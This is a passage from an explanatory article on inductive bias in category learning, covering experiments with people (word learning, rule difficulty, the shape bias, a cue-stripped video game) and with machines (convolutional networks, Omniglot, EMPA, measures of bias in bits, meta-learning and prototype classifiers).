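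Order therefore explains most of the conflict. Spencer and colleagues' supplementary experiments support this, although they interpreted the results differently. When the sets of three came first and the pictures were still side by side, the figures were 25 per cent after one example and 17 per cent after three in one experiment, and 16 and 11 per cent in the other. The effect had shrunk a great deal without any change in timing. Goldberg, Emberson and Treves (2015), in *Experiments test whether sequential vs. simultaneous presentation (1) or identical exemplars (2)*, found the original effect under both kinds of timing with 511 online participants. They compared different people to avoid effects of one trial on another.

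Lewis and Frank think that people who had already seen three green peppers generalised narrowly from a single green pepper because they treated it as the fourth. This account doesn't quite fit the finding that it made no difference whether the single pepper had the same name as the earlier ones or a new one. Lewis and Frank suggest that participants paid little attention to the names because nobody tested them on these.

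Caplan (2025), in *Word learning as category formation*, reanalysed Lewis and Frank's data using only the trials that each person saw first. People generalised more narrowly from three examples than from one, and somewhat more broadly when the pictures appeared one at a time. The number of examples had a much larger effect than the timing. In later trials neither mattered, probably because people had got used to giving narrow answers.

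The size principle alone does not predict an effect of timing. Caplan proposes a model that stores the features of the first examples, gives more weight to features that appear repeatedly, and makes only small revisions afterwards, without ever comparing a list of hypotheses. In *Learning Words in Space and Time*, Jenkins, Samuelson and colleagues simulated interactions between groups of neurons, and their model fitted Spencer and colleagues' results better than a flexible version of the Bayesian model did. However, those results include the reversal, which depended partly on the order of the trials, so a good fit to them is not strong evidence about the effect of timing. The finding that people narrow a category after several similar examples has held up well, but it does not show that they calculate probabilities, since much simpler processes can produce the same behaviour.

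### Examples chosen by a teacher

The size principle applies only if the examples come from inside the category. In a companion study, Xu and Tenenbaum reported that people generalised more narrowly from examples supplied by a teacher who knew the category than from examples supplied by someone who did not. Lewis and Frank repeated that study in five experiments in *Understanding the Effect of Social Context on Learning* and again found an effect, though a smaller one. People therefore seem to take account of how the examples were produced, as they should according to the theory of teaching.

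In *Learning a Doubly-Exponential Number of Concepts From Few Examples*, Sucholutsky, Zhao and colleagues looked for the limit of what a teacher can convey with four pictures. Each picture showed an alien, and eight invented words described features such as a round body or a dashed left antenna. "Vex", for instance, meant that the body was solid, so it applied to the second and fourth aliens.

A word can apply to four aliens in 2^4 = 16 patterns, but a teacher can use only one pattern from each pair of opposites, which leaves eight. Otherwise, a word could be ambiguous. If the second and fourth aliens had solid bodies and the first and third had dashed antennae, a word for the second and fourth could mean either "solid body" or "no dashed antenna". In general, k examples can convey at most 2^(k−1) features with two values each. Eight such features can combine in 2^8 = 256 ways, so someone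 who has learned all eight words can describe 256 different aliens.

In the experiment, 48 adults went through the words one at a time. For each word, an imaginary local expert pointed to the aliens it described, and the participants wrote down what they thought it meant. They were right 65 per cent of the time. They then chose which of the eight words applied to each of 30 aliens. On average they got all eight words right for 40 per cent of the aliens, compared with 20 per cent for people who had only the four pictures with their full descriptions. Random guessing would get all eight right once in 256 attempts. OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model that can process text and images, also did better with the step-by-step lesson. It got 76 per cent of the individual words right with the lesson and 50 per cent, no better than chance, without it.

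Learning "256 concepts from four examples" is less extraordinary than it sounds, because the participants learned eight words and the 256 concepts are combinations of those words. Each of the four aliens came with a yes or no for each word, so the participants received 32 labels, four for each word. They could also already recognise round bodies and dashed lines, so they only had to work out which word went with which feature. Even so, eight words is a lot to learn from the same four pictures.

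One of the words, "yolm", meant having a solid tip on the right antenna, but it applied to all four aliens, so the examples also fitted "alien" or "has a body". Still, 23 of the 48 participants worked out the correct meaning. Sucholutsky and colleagues suggest that people expected "yolm" to be informative and to be the same sort of word as the other seven. Those expectations are also an inductive bias, about the teacher and the language rather than aliens.

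### Which rules people find hard

If people prefer simple rules, they should need fewer examples to learn them than to learn complex ones. Roger Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins ran the classic test in 1961. Their eight objects were large or small, black or white, and triangles or squares. Each category contained four of them. There are 70 such categories, but they fall into only six types if we ignore which particular features and values define them. Participants classified one object at a time and were told after each whether they were right.

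Categories that depended on one feature, such as "black", were the easiest to learn. Those that depended on a combination of two features, such as "black triangles and white squares", were the next easiest, and three other types were harder. In the hardest type, changing any single feature of an object moves it into or out of the category, so people have little choice but to memorise all eight objects.

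Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman, in *The Logical Primitives of Thought*, credit Jacob Feldman with showing in 2000 that the length of a rule's shortest logical description is a good guide to its difficulty. "Red or square" needs only one logical connective. "Red or square but not both" needs five if we write it with "and", "or" and "not":

(red and not square) or (not red and square)

People find the longer rule harder. Rule length also explains much of what Shepard and his colleagues found. A rule for the easiest type of category needs one mention of a feature, a rule for "black triangles and white squares" needs four, and a rule for the hardest type needs ten.

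But length does not always predict difficulty. One of the three middle types includes categories such as "large triangles and black squares". This category needs four mentions, just as "black triangles and white squares" does, yet Shepard's participants found it harder. Attention may explain the difference, because people can ignore size when they sort black triangles and white squares but must track all three features to sort large triangles and black squares.

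The length of a rule depends on the language used to express it. If people's thinking had a basic operation for "one or the other but not both", then "red or square but not both" would be as short as "red or square". To investigate which basic operations people use, Piantadosi and colleagues taught people more than 100 concepts and worked out which set of operations would best predict the learning curves. Some of the concepts were about relations between objects, such as "objects with the same shape as another object in the set".

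The set of operations that best matched people's learning was fairly large, and included ways of saying "every object" and "some object" but not "every property". Very small sets matched it less well. For example, "and", "or" and "not" can all be built from the single operation "not both", but "red and square" would then be more complicated than "not both red and square", which seems unlikely for people. Experiments can therefore partly settle which language to use when measuring simplicity for people, although mathematics cannot. The result applies to adults who have used words like "and", "every" and "some" for most of their lives, and Piantadosi and colleagues accept that some of the operations may be learned. They add that many everyday categories, especially natural kinds, may not be rules of this sort.

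### Toddlers who learned to look at shape

When two-year-olds hear a new name for an object, they tend to apply it to other things of the same shape and to pay less attention to texture, size or colour. Psychologists call this the *shape bias*. It helps a child learning English, because most things called "cup" or "spoon" have similar shapes but come in many colours and materials.

In 2002, Linda Smith and her colleagues tested whether children could acquire a bias towards shape from the words they learn. According to Feinman and Lake's *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks*, the researchers taught toddlers the names of four kinds of object in weekly play sessions. Objects with the same name always had the same shape. Afterwards, the toddlers generalised new names for new objects by shape 70 per cent of the time. The team also found that these children later learned object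 names faster outside the laboratory than children who had not had the lessons.

This is direct evidence that people can learn a bias from earlier categories and then need fewer examples of later ones. The lessons helped because the names the toddlers heard at home followed the same pattern as those in the play sessions. If objects in their language were named mainly by material, the same lessons might have slowed their learning.

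The link between shape and vocabulary also appears without special lessons. Feinman and Lake cite a 2004 study by Gershkoff-Stowe and Smith that followed toddlers over a series of sessions. Children whose choices shifted more towards shape also gained more words, with a correlation of 0.81. This correlation could arise because attention to shape helps children learn words, because learning words draws their attention to shape, or because both develop with age. The teaching experiment is more informative because the researchers changed what the children experienced.

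Even so, it cannot show that the shape bias comes entirely from experience. Toddlers might be born ready to learn that names go with shapes, and find it much harder to learn that names go with colours. To test that, researchers would have to give other toddlers equally good lessons with names organised by colour, and compare how quickly the two groups learned the pattern.

### A video game without familiar cues

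Another way to study a bias is to make it useless and see how much worse people do. Rachit Dubey and colleagues did this in 2018 with a simple platform game. Someone playing such a game for the first time already knows that the figure that looks like a person is probably the one to control, that ladders are for climbing, that keys open doors, that spikes are dangerous, and that things fall down.

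The researchers made versions of the game that removed this kind of help:

- Plain blocks replaced recognisable objects such as keys and ladders.
- Extra blocks made it hard to tell which objects mattered.
- Background textures hid which surfaces people could walk on or climb.
- Things that worked in the same way no longer looked alike.
- A 90-degree rotation made gravity pull sideways.

Several of these changes slowed players substantially. When the researchers hid all the main cues about objects at once, players took over 20 minutes to finish, up from under 2. They explored almost at random, and many said they had resorted to memorising what to do.

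To check whether the altered games were simply harder to see and understand, whatever a player knew beforehand, the researchers used a program that learned by trial and error and knew nothing about keys or ladders. Plain blocks, distracting objects and misleading textures hardly affected it. It slowed down when similar things no longer looked alike, which suggests that this change removed information any learner could use. The results support the conclusion that people's earlier knowledge made the difference, although the program played a smaller game than the people did.

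The tenfold increase is probably an underestimate of how much prior knowledge helps people, because even in the hardest version, players could still see edges and shapes, find their way around a screen and press keys deliberately. They also expected objects to persist and actions to have consequences.

The study is also relevant to the dispute about how much practice people and machines need to learn to drive. An essay on the forum LessWrong used it to argue that much of the apparent gap in sample efficiency comes from prior knowledge. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes agreed that a teenager's life experience must be counted, but replied that no existing general-purpose algorithm could learn from 18 years of varied experience and then learn to drive in 30 hours. Dubey's experiment cannot settle the disagreement, because it shows that prior knowledge saves people a great deal of time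 but doesn't measure how efficiently they acquired that knowledge.

### Innate or learned?

The people in all of these experiments had already learned a great many categories, so the results cannot establish which biases are innate. Some of the knowledge they used is clearly learned, such as the powers of two or the fact that keys open doors. It is much harder to tell with other biases. Players may expect things to fall because this expectation is innate, because they have watched things fall all their lives, or for both reasons.

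Testing younger people helps only a little in finding out whether a bias is innate or learned. A three-year-old in Xu and Tenenbaum's study had already heard people use words for three years, and even a baby has some experience. The age at which a bias appears does not settle the question, because children may learn a bias quickly and an innate bias may mature slowly. The mathematical models also leave the question open, because their equations are the same whether a prior came from genes, school or the previous trial.

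The proofs show that a learner with no bias cannot acquire one from earlier tasks, so even the toddlers in Smith's study must have started life with one. It could be a specific expectation about objects and their shapes, or just a general tendency to expect past patterns to continue.

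## Experiments with machines whose bias is built in

Unlike a parent, a programmer can start a machine learner from random settings, build in a single assumption and measure how many fewer examples it then needs, at least for a particular task.

### Where a designer can put an assumption

The choice of input features is already a bias. The tennis learner receives data on the sky, temperature, humidity and wind but not the day of the week, so it can never learn that a player is free only on Saturdays. A neural network's *architecture*, the layout of its units and connections, also makes some rules easier to learn than others. Many architectures build in a *symmetry*, which is a change to the input that should not affect the answer. For example, a photograph of a cat still shows a cat if the cat moves ten pixels to the left. Designers can also teach a network a symmetry through *data augmentation*,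 which means adding altered copies of each example to the training data.

*Regularisation* adds a penalty during training to encourage a property the designer wants, such as smaller weights, at the expense of a little accuracy on the examples. The most explicit way to build in a bias is to write a *generative model*, which describes how examples of a category are produced. The learner then infers the process that probably produced a given example.

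### Convolution

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels is a list of 3,072 numbers, three for each pixel. In a *fully connected* network, every unit in the first layer has its own weight for each of these numbers, so a layer of 10,000 units has about 31 million weights. A *convolutional* network instead slides small filters across the image. Each filter uses the same weights at every position, so ten filters that each cover 3 by 3 pixels need only 270 weights.

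A convolutional network is built on the assumptions that neighbouring pixels are related and that a pattern worth detecting in one place is worth detecting everywhere. If the network adds up each filter's responses over the whole image, its output doesn't depend on where the pattern was. This works for recognising cats, but not for a category that depends on position, such as "the bright spot is on the left".

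Convolutional networks usually need fewer examples than fully connected ones to learn about images, but it is hard to prove why. A wide enough fully connected network can compute anything a convolutional one can, because training could set the unnecessary weights to zero and make the rest the same at every position in the image. *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* (Li, Zhang and Arora, 2020) proves that on some tasks, standard training methods need far more examples to train a fully connected network than a convolutional one.

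If we scrambled the pixels of every image in the same way, in both training and testing, people could no longer recognise anything, but a fully connected network would do just as well as before. Its random initial weights and its training treat all pixels alike, so it cannot use the fact that some pixels are neighbours.

In one of Li and colleagues' examples, an image is a row of d pixels, all black except two white ones. The learner has to tell whether the white pixels are next to each other or have one black pixel between them. A convolutional network can give the same answer wherever the pair is, so one example of each kind is enough. Seven random examples include both kinds with more than 95 per cent probability, however long the row is.

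Suppose a fully connected network has been trained on fewer than d/10 examples. Each example has two white pixels, so at least four fifths of the pixels have been black in every example. If both white pixels in a new image are among these, we can rearrange the always-black pixels so that a neighbouring pair becomes a separated pair, while every training image stays the same. A learner unaffected by scrambling must treat the two new images alike, so it does no better than chance on them. Li and colleagues prove that such a learner needs at least d/10 examples to bring its average error down to a quarter, which is 100 examples for a row of 1,000 pixels and 100,000 for a row of a million.

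The gap can be even larger with plain gradient descent, the basic method of adjusting weights in small steps. Each image is a list of d numbers, or a point in d-dimensional space, and rotating all the points together does not affect how a fully connected network learns by this method. In a second task, the label depends on whether the squares of the first half of the numbers add up to more than the squares of the second half. The fully connected network in effect has to find the right rule among all its rotated versions. A rotation in d dimensions has d(d−1)/2 adjustable angles, and each label provides at most one bit of information, so the number of examples the network needs grows with d². The number a convolutional network needs does not depend on d.

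In a related task, the learner must predict a weighted sum of the squares of its inputs. With 3,072 inputs, a fully connected network needs at least 2.4 million examples to get its error down to half that of always answering zero. A suitable convolutional network can learn the task perfectly from 3,072 examples.

Li and colleagues chose these tasks to make the gap provable, so the figures do not apply to recognising cats. They also trained convolutional and fully connected networks to identify the stronger of two colour channels in a photograph, and the convolutional networks did consistently better. The proofs show that the bias comes from the architecture and the training method together, since the fully connected network could have expressed the right rule.

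### Learning a character from one drawing

Convolution is a fairly general assumption about images. In *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction* (2015), Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum tested a much more specific assumption about how people write. They collected Omniglot, a set of 1,623 characters from 50 writing systems with 20 drawings of each, and recorded the pen movements as well as the images.

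Their system, Bayesian program learning, represents each character as a small program for drawing it. It assumes that a character comes about as follows:

1. The writer settles on a number of strokes, and on the number of separate movements in each stroke.
2. Each stroke combines basic movements from a library, and each movement depends on the one before.
3. A new stroke starts at the beginning, at the end or somewhere along an earlier stroke, or else in a place of its own.
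4. Each time someone draws the character, the hand wobbles a little, and the whole drawing may shift or stretch.

The researchers built in this structure, but the system learned the library of movements and the probability of each choice from 30 alphabets. Given one image of a new character, it looks for the five programs most likely to have produced that image. To judge whether a second image shows the same character, it adjusts these programs to the second image and calculates how probable that image is.

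In the main test, the learner saw one image of an unfamiliar character and had to find the same character among 20 from the same alphabet, drawn by someone else. Guessing would be wrong 95 per cent of the time. People were wrong 4.5 per cent of the time and the system 3.3 per cent. The error rate was 8.0 per cent for a network designed to compare pairs of images, 13.5 per cent for a standard convolutional network and 38.8 per cent for a simple comparison of the shapes.

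Lake and colleagues then removed parts of the system. When they required every character to be a single stroke, its error rate rose to 14.0 per cent. When they removed what it had learned about how drawings of the same character vary, the rate rose to 11.0 per cent. Both the built-in structure and the learned prior therefore reduced errors.

The system could also draw new examples of a character. Judges compared nine examples drawn by people with nine drawn by the system and identified the system's 52 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50 per cent. They did no better when the people and the system had to invent a new character in the style of an alphabet. When the judges watched films of the characters being drawn, they were right 59 per cent of the time.

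Two details complicate the comparison with people and networks. The system learned from recorded pen movements, while the networks had only images, so some of its advantage came from better data. People could probably have done better than 4.5 per cent, because they answered quickly and had no reward for accuracy.

### Where Omniglot stands now

Neural networks have since overtaken the 2015 system at recognising characters, but often on easier versions of the test. Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2019), in *The Omniglot challenge*, found that many researchers mixed characters from different alphabets, which are easier to tell apart, and rotated each training character to make three more. Prototypical networks, which learn to measure how similar two images are, had an error rate of 4.0 per cent under these conditions but 13.7 per cent on the original test.

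Polis and Ilin (2021), in *A Relational Model for One-Shot Classification*, returned to the original test with a network that matches parts of one image to parts of another. Its error rate was 2.5 per cent without any rotated characters, and zero when it used the assumption that the 20 images to be identified all showed different characters.

The error rate depends heavily on the number of background alphabets. Most people know only one or a few alphabets, so Lake and colleagues also recommend training on just five. The table gives the percentage of errors on the original test, without the assumption that all the images show different characters.

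| Learner | 30 background alphabets | 5 background alphabets |
|---|---|---|
| People | 4.5 | – |
| Bayesian program learning | 3.3 | 4.2 |
| Standard convolutional network | 13.5 | 23.2 |
| Prototypical network | 13.7 | 30.1 |
| Polis and Ilin's network | 2.5 | 21 |
| The same network with rotated characters added | 1.8 | 4.9 |

With five alphabets, Polis and Ilin's network made five times as many errors as the 2015 system. Adding rotated characters nearly closed the gap, but this also assumes that a rotated character is as good as a new one for learning to tell characters apart. The network needed either more data or more assumptions built in by its designers.

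Recognition scores are now close to 100 per cent. *A Novel Lightweight Multi-Scale Branching Encoder for Few-Shot Image Classification* (2026) cites a 2022 method that reached 98.7 per cent accuracy with one example of each of 20 characters, and 99.9 per cent with only five characters to tell apart. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) uses the characters to test whether models that process both images and text still recognise a shape after a transformation.

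Lake and colleagues complained in 2019 that researchers had neglected the drawing tasks. Later work made progress by building in more structure. *Generating new concepts with hybrid neuro-symbolic models* (2020) compared three neural models of drawing and found that the one that most explicitly assembled characters from parts generalised best. The model in *Abstracted Gaussian Prototypes for True One-Shot Concept Learning* (2024) used no background alphabets. It was good but not excellent at recognising characters from a single example, and strong at drawing new ones. The number of examples it needed over its whole history was therefore as small as the number it needed for a new category, which was possible only because its designers supplied all of its bias.

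### A game player that expects objects and goals

Built-in knowledge can also speed up learning by trial and error. *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021) describes EMPA, a system that learns simple video games. EMPA receives a list of objects and their positions instead of raw pixels. Each of its hypotheses is a complete set of rules for how each type of object moves, what happens when two types touch, and when the player wins or loses.

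With ten types of object, there are more than 3.6 × 10^37 possible rulebooks, but the answers to about 125 well-chosen yes-or-no questions would be enough to single out one. EMPA gives every rulebook the same prior, so its assumptions about the rules are entirely a hard bias. It also assumes that contact between the same two types always has the same effect, so after touching one deadly object it can avoid all others of that type. To learn quickly, it plans to touch things it has not touched before, and it tests its plans by simulating the game.

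The researchers compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 games. All objects appeared as plain coloured blocks, so players could not recognise a key or a monster by sight. Efficiency depended on how many levels a player completed and how few steps this took. EMPA was within a factor of ten of human efficiency on 79 games, and did better than people on about two thirds of the 90. Double DQN, a standard neural network method that starts with no knowledge of games, was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. In a game where the player must fetch a key and avoid dangerous creatures, people and EMPA could finish every level within 500 steps. Double DQN took 100,000 steps to win four levels and had not won the fifth after a million.

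EMPA's bias was unusually well matched to the test. Its rulebooks use part of the language programmers use to write games of this kind, so the true rules were almost always among its hypotheses. Tsividis and colleagues accept that EMPA may not work as well in environments that fit its assumptions less closely. They also say that Double DQN was not meant as a serious rival, and that it still acts at random during the 1,000 or so steps in which people usually finish a game.

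EMPA's advantage came both from generalising well and from using its knowledge of objects to choose which examples to look for. When the researchers replaced this deliberate exploration with random moves, EMPA failed about as many games as Double DQN.

### Measuring bias in bits

Error rates show that a bias helps, but not how large it is. Boopathy, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Model-agnostic Measure of Generalization Difficulty*, proposed a measure of how much bias a task requires. Take all the hypotheses in some large space that fit the training examples, and find what share of them also reach a chosen error rate on new cases. The required bias in bits is

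I = −log₂(share of the fitting hypotheses that also generalise)

If half of them generalise, the task requires one bit of bias. If only one in 1,024 does, it requires ten.

In the tennis example, three labelled days leave 2,097,152 possible categories, and only one is right about all 21 unseen days, so the learner needs 21 bits to find it. If the learner has to get only 16 of the 21 days right, 27,896 categories are good enough, and it needs about 6.2 bits. If we count only the 109 simple rules, three fit the labelled days, and the learner needs just 1.6 bits to be right about every day. The task is no easier, because the other 19.4 bits went into choosing the 109 rules and the measure no longer counts them.

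The same happens with real tasks. The 2023 study calculated upper bounds on the requirement, using a vast space of all functions that vary more slowly than a certain limit. The follow-up, *Towards Exact Computation of Inductive Bias*, estimated the requirement directly in two narrower spaces, one of smooth functions and the other of neural networks trained on the examples.

| Task | Vast space (upper bound) | Smooth functions | Trained neural networks |
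|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | 4.4 × 10^9 | 29 | 1.0 |
| Handwritten digits | 1.5 × 10^16 | 2,568 | 37.6 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 3.4 × 10^32 | 2,670 | 327.3 |
| Omniglot, one example per character | 1.8 × 10^145 | 2,857 | 1,925.6 |

The two studies used slightly different versions of the pole and Omniglot tasks, but that cannot explain differences this large. For handwritten digits, assuming that the learner is a neural network removes most of the 2,568 bits.

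Omniglot requires the most bias in every column, even though its images are simple. The learner has to turn a set of labelled images into a classifier, so its input has many more dimensions than a single photograph. The required bias grows exponentially with the number of dimensions in which the data actually vary. An ordinary network also lacks the assumption that a new image relates to its label in the same way as the example images relate to theirs.

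The researchers got the figures for neural networks by training many networks from different starting points, fitting a curve to their error rates, and using it to estimate how rare a very low error would be. A requirement of 37.6 bits means that about one trained network in 200 billion would be good enough. Nobody can train that many, so the estimate depends on the curve being accurate far beyond the data. Requirements of thousands of bits are even harder to check.

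The same method can measure how much inductive bias a particular design supplies, by calculating how rare its published error rate would be among the networks in the space. On photographs of house numbers, AlexNet, an early convolutional network, scores 67.5 bits, and DenseNet, a later one, scores 507.1. A plain fully connected network scores zero, because a typical network in the space does at least as well. On Omniglot, five few-shot methods score between 1,400 and 2,500 bits.

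These scores can mislead, because anything that lowers the error raises them. In the 2023 study, a vision transformer scores 2.46 × 10^41 bits on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and a convolutional network scores 2.36 × 10^41, although the transformer's design assumes less about images. But that transformer had already trained on hundreds of millions of other photographs, so its score includes what it learned from them. Even a linear classifier, which is poor at recognising photographs, scores 2.06 × 10^41. The measure is more useful for comparing tasks within one hypothesis space than for ranking designs.

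### Hard constraints and soft preferences

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and learns which patches should exchange information. Unlike a convolutional network, it does not have to treat neighbouring pixels as related. When Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced the design in 2020, it did slightly worse than comparable convolutional networks after training only on ImageNet's roughly 1.3 million images, but overtook them after pretraining on up to 300 million. The convolutional constraint was useful while data were limited, but with enough data the transformer could learn what it needed about images without it.

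Convolution does not fully guarantee the symmetry it is meant to provide. Wilson cites a 2023 finding by Gruver and colleagues that trained vision transformers can respond more consistently than convolutional networks when an image is shifted. Convolutional networks usually discard some positions between layers, so a small shift can change which details they keep.

Wilson recommends turning such constraints into preferences. For example, one could start with a fully connected network and penalise any weight that a convolutional network would lack and any difference between weights that it would share. Like his polynomial, the network would then depart from the simpler pattern only where the data required it.

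He reports that Finzi and colleagues tested a more practical version in 2021. On molecules, whose properties do not change when they rotate, a soft preference for rotational symmetry worked as well as a hard constraint, and the network came close to perfect symmetry after very little data. When the symmetry was only approximate or absent, the soft version did much better than the hard one. In theory, a correct hard constraint should still save some examples, because the learner needs no evidence for it, but these tests suggest that the saving can be small.

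A particle physics study shows how much a soft preference can add when data is plentiful. In *Softly Induced Functional Simplicity*, Glowacki (2026) trained transformers on 200,000 sprays of particles to distinguish those produced by W bosons from those produced by gluons. The laws of physics are the same for observers moving at different speeds, but detectors disturb this symmetry in the recorded data. Training for one version of the network therefore included a small penalty whenever a change in the observer's speed altered the output.

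Accuracy on familiar kinds of particle was almost the same with the penalty (94.0 per cent) as without it (94.2 per cent). When similar Z bosons replaced the W bosons, accuracy was 78.4 per cent with the penalty and 76.6 per cent without it. With top quarks, which are very different, the figures were 54.1 and 52.6 per cent, hardly better than guessing. The gains on unfamiliar particles are small and come from three training runs per version. Glowacki did not test a hard constraint, so the study supports soft preferences over no preference but does not show whether they are better than strict symmetry.

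### The bitter lesson

In 2019 Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, published a short essay, *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that researchers keep building their own understanding of a problem into their programs, which helps at first, but that general methods, mainly search and learning, overtake these programs as computing power gets cheaper. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

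Recognition on Omniglot partly followed this pattern. Within six years, a network with no built-in knowledge of pen strokes outperformed a system designed around them, but only when it was trained on 30 alphabets. When trained on five, it did slightly worse than that system, even with rotated characters added.

A common reply to Sutton is that general methods have a bias too, as the counting proofs show they must. Sutton himself mentions in his essay that modern vision networks still use convolution and certain kinds of invariance. His argument is therefore best read as advice to prefer weak, widely useful biases to detailed knowledge of one subject.

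That is good advice when data and computing power will keep growing, but it is less helpful when someone has ten examples of something new and no related data. Bayesian program learning and EMPA did well in that situation because their designers had built in many of the necessary assumptions. However, each system handles only one kind of problem, and someone would have to write new assumptions for another kind.

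Tsividis and colleagues expect that other methods, such as meta-learning or simulated evolution, could give a machine similar biases without people writing these assumptions by hand. They leave open how much of this knowledge a machine can acquire purely from experience.

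## Experiments with machines that learn their bias from earlier data

A machine can also learn its bias by training on other data first. Bayesian program learning and EMPA depended on designers who understood pen strokes and video games, respectively. A network that learns its bias depends instead on earlier data, usually a lot of it, that resembles the new task in relevant ways.

### One label per cluster

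Suppose someone weighs 1,000 foreign coins and finds that about half weigh close to 3 grams and the rest close to 8. A friend says that one of the light coins is a "tibo" and that one of the heavy coins isn't. Anyone who expects coins of similar weight to share a name can now classify the other 998.

There are 2^1000 ways to divide the coins into tibos and others. If all coins in a cluster must get the same label, the two clusters leave only four ways, and two labels, one per cluster, are enough to choose among them. With ten clusters there would be 1,024 possible categories, and one label per cluster would still be enough to identify the right one. Labelling coins at random is less efficient, because some labels go to clusters that already have one. If the ten clusters are equally common, it takes about 29 random labels on average to reach them all.

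The learner needs few labels because it has already found the clusters from unlabelled coins. But if "tibo" means a coin minted before 1950, and the mint produced coins of both weights before and after that date, the clusters don't help.

### Dividing up the world before naming it

The online essay *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics* applies this idea to children. If a child's view of a scene contains a million bits, there are 2^(2^1,000,000) possible yes-or-no categories of scenes. Choosing among them by labelled examples alone would take far more examples than there are atoms in the known universe, yet children often learn a word from a handful of examples or even one. The essay concludes that children must choose a word's meaning from a relatively small set of candidates. In its first, deliberately crude model, the child sorts what she sees into clusters and then needs about one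 named example per cluster.

Adults never name most of the things a baby sees, so children have to learn categories from few named examples. Northwestern University's *Infants can use a few labeled examples* describes research on how a few named objects can help infants begin to learn a new category.

For words to be useful, different people must also arrive at roughly the same clusters. The essay tests this on a small standard data set of about 150 irises, each with four measurements. A clustering program ran twice from different starting points. Specifying a flower's cluster in either run took about 1.57 bits, but only about 0.22 bits for someone who already knew its cluster in the other run. According to the essay, two learners' clusters must match if both learners expect the same new data, the attributes are independent of one another within each cluster, and the cluster remains clear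 when any one attribute is missing.

Both runs used the same four measurements, and the essay acknowledges that its model assumes shared features. It therefore doesn't settle whether the clusters exist in the world or result from the learner's choice of what to measure. The two clusters of coins disappear if we sort the coins by date, and the ugly duckling theorem implies that all clusters disappear if every possible property counts equally.

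Some clusters survive many changes of features. Dogs resemble one another in face, fur, bark and genes, so a learner could ignore any one of these and still tell dogs from cats. This fact about dogs helps explain why people agree about them. But dogs don't form a cluster by their distance from the nearest church, or by countless other properties nobody would think to list, so the learner still needs a reason to attend to properties like face and fur instead.

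### Learning from related tasks

Baxter worked out when a learner can get such a preference from earlier tasks. He assumes that all the tasks come from one probability distribution, called the *environment*. One task might be to recognise Mary's face, and the next to recognise somebody else's. The learner starts with a family of hypothesis classes. It looks for one class that contains a good rule for each task it has seen, then uses that class for later tasks. In a neural network, choosing a class can mean choosing a set of features that all the tasks share, with a separate final layer for each task.

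In Baxter's analysis of such networks, the number of examples needed per task grows in proportion to

a + b/n

where n is the number of tasks, a is the number of examples a task would need if the right features were already known, and b measures the complexity of the feature sets the learner has to choose from. The number of tasks needed to find features that also work for new tasks grows in proportion to b.

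Suppose a = 50 and b = 10,000, ignoring the constants. A learner that tackles one task alone needs 10,050 examples. If it learns 10,000 tasks together, it needs only 51 examples of each, or 510,000 in total, and every later task then takes about 50. If the early tasks had no value of their own, it would take 51 later tasks to save as many examples as the early ones used.

The guarantee applies to the average over tasks in the environment. If the best rule in the learned class for each task has an average error of 1 per cent, then at most one new task in ten can have a best error of 10 per cent or more. The guarantee does not cover tasks from a different environment. A designer must also supply the family of classes, because the counting proofs imply that even a machine that learns its bias must start with some bias.

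A learned bias can be as simple as a single number. Jose and Simeone (2021), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Meta-Learning and Applications*, describe a learner that chooses its estimate w by minimising

average loss on the examples + (λ/2) × (w − u)²

Here u is a typical value from earlier tasks, and λ controls how strongly u pulls on the estimate. Suppose a tennis club wants to know a new member's favourite temperature, and earlier members averaged 21 degrees. She names 27 degrees on one occasion. With squared loss and λ = 2, the learner estimates 24. Ordinary regularisation, which pulls estimates towards zero, would give 13.5.

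The club could be misled because it has met too few members or because it has asked each of them too few times. For learners that train and test on separate examples within each task, Jose and Simeone show that the average gap between performance on old tasks and on new ones is at most

√(2σ²I / N)

where N is the number of tasks, σ² reflects how much the losses vary, and I is the amount of information the learned bias contains about the particular data it came from. With the same I, halving this limit takes four times as many tasks. If the learner trains and tests on the same examples, a second term appears, which depends on the number of examples per task.

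A widely used method, model-agnostic meta-learning or MAML, learns a network's starting weights:

1. Copy the network and train the copy briefly on a few examples of one task.
2. Test the copy on other examples of the same task.
3. Adjust the original's weights so that a copy trained in the same way would do better.
4. Repeat with another task.

The original gradually reaches a point from which a short period of training is enough for any similar task.

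### When one to five pictures are enough

Ordinary pretraining can produce much the same benefit without this procedure. In *Neural representational geometry underlies few-shot concept learning*, Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky (2022) froze the weights of ResNet50, a convolutional network that had learned to sort photographs into 1,000 categories such as "bee" and "acorn". They then tested it on pairs of categories from a further 1,000 that it had never seen, such as coatis (relatives of the raccoon) and numbats (small Australian marsupials).

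The network's feature layer turns each photograph into 2,048 numbers, which are the coordinates of a point. A *prototype classifier* averages the points for the example coatis and the example numbats separately. It then labels each new photograph as the animal whose average is nearer.

Averaged over all pairs, this method was right 92.0 per cent of the time with one photograph of each animal and 98.6 per cent with five. Guessing would give 50 per cent. With five photographs, the same method was right about 66 per cent of the time using raw pixels and 56 per cent using an untrained network. The classifier only takes averages and compares distances, so most of the useful bias was in the representation that the network had learned from earlier categories. But choosing between two categories is easier than choosing among 20, which the main test with handwritten characters required.

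The researchers also derived a formula for the error. They treat the points for each category as a stretched cloud. For photographs of category a, when the alternative is category b, the error depends on four properties:

- The *signal*, s, is the squared distance between the centres of the two clouds, relative to the size of cloud a.
- The *size difference*, r, is the squared radius of b divided by that of a, minus one. Sorscher and colleagues call this "bias", but it isn't an inductive bias.
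- The *dimension*, D, is roughly the number of directions in which cloud a varies substantially.
- The *overlaps*, o_a and o_b, measure how much each cloud varies along the line between the two centres.

With m examples of each category, the main terms give a signal-to-noise ratio of

SNR = ½ × (s + r/m) / √(1/(Dm) + o_b/m + o_a)

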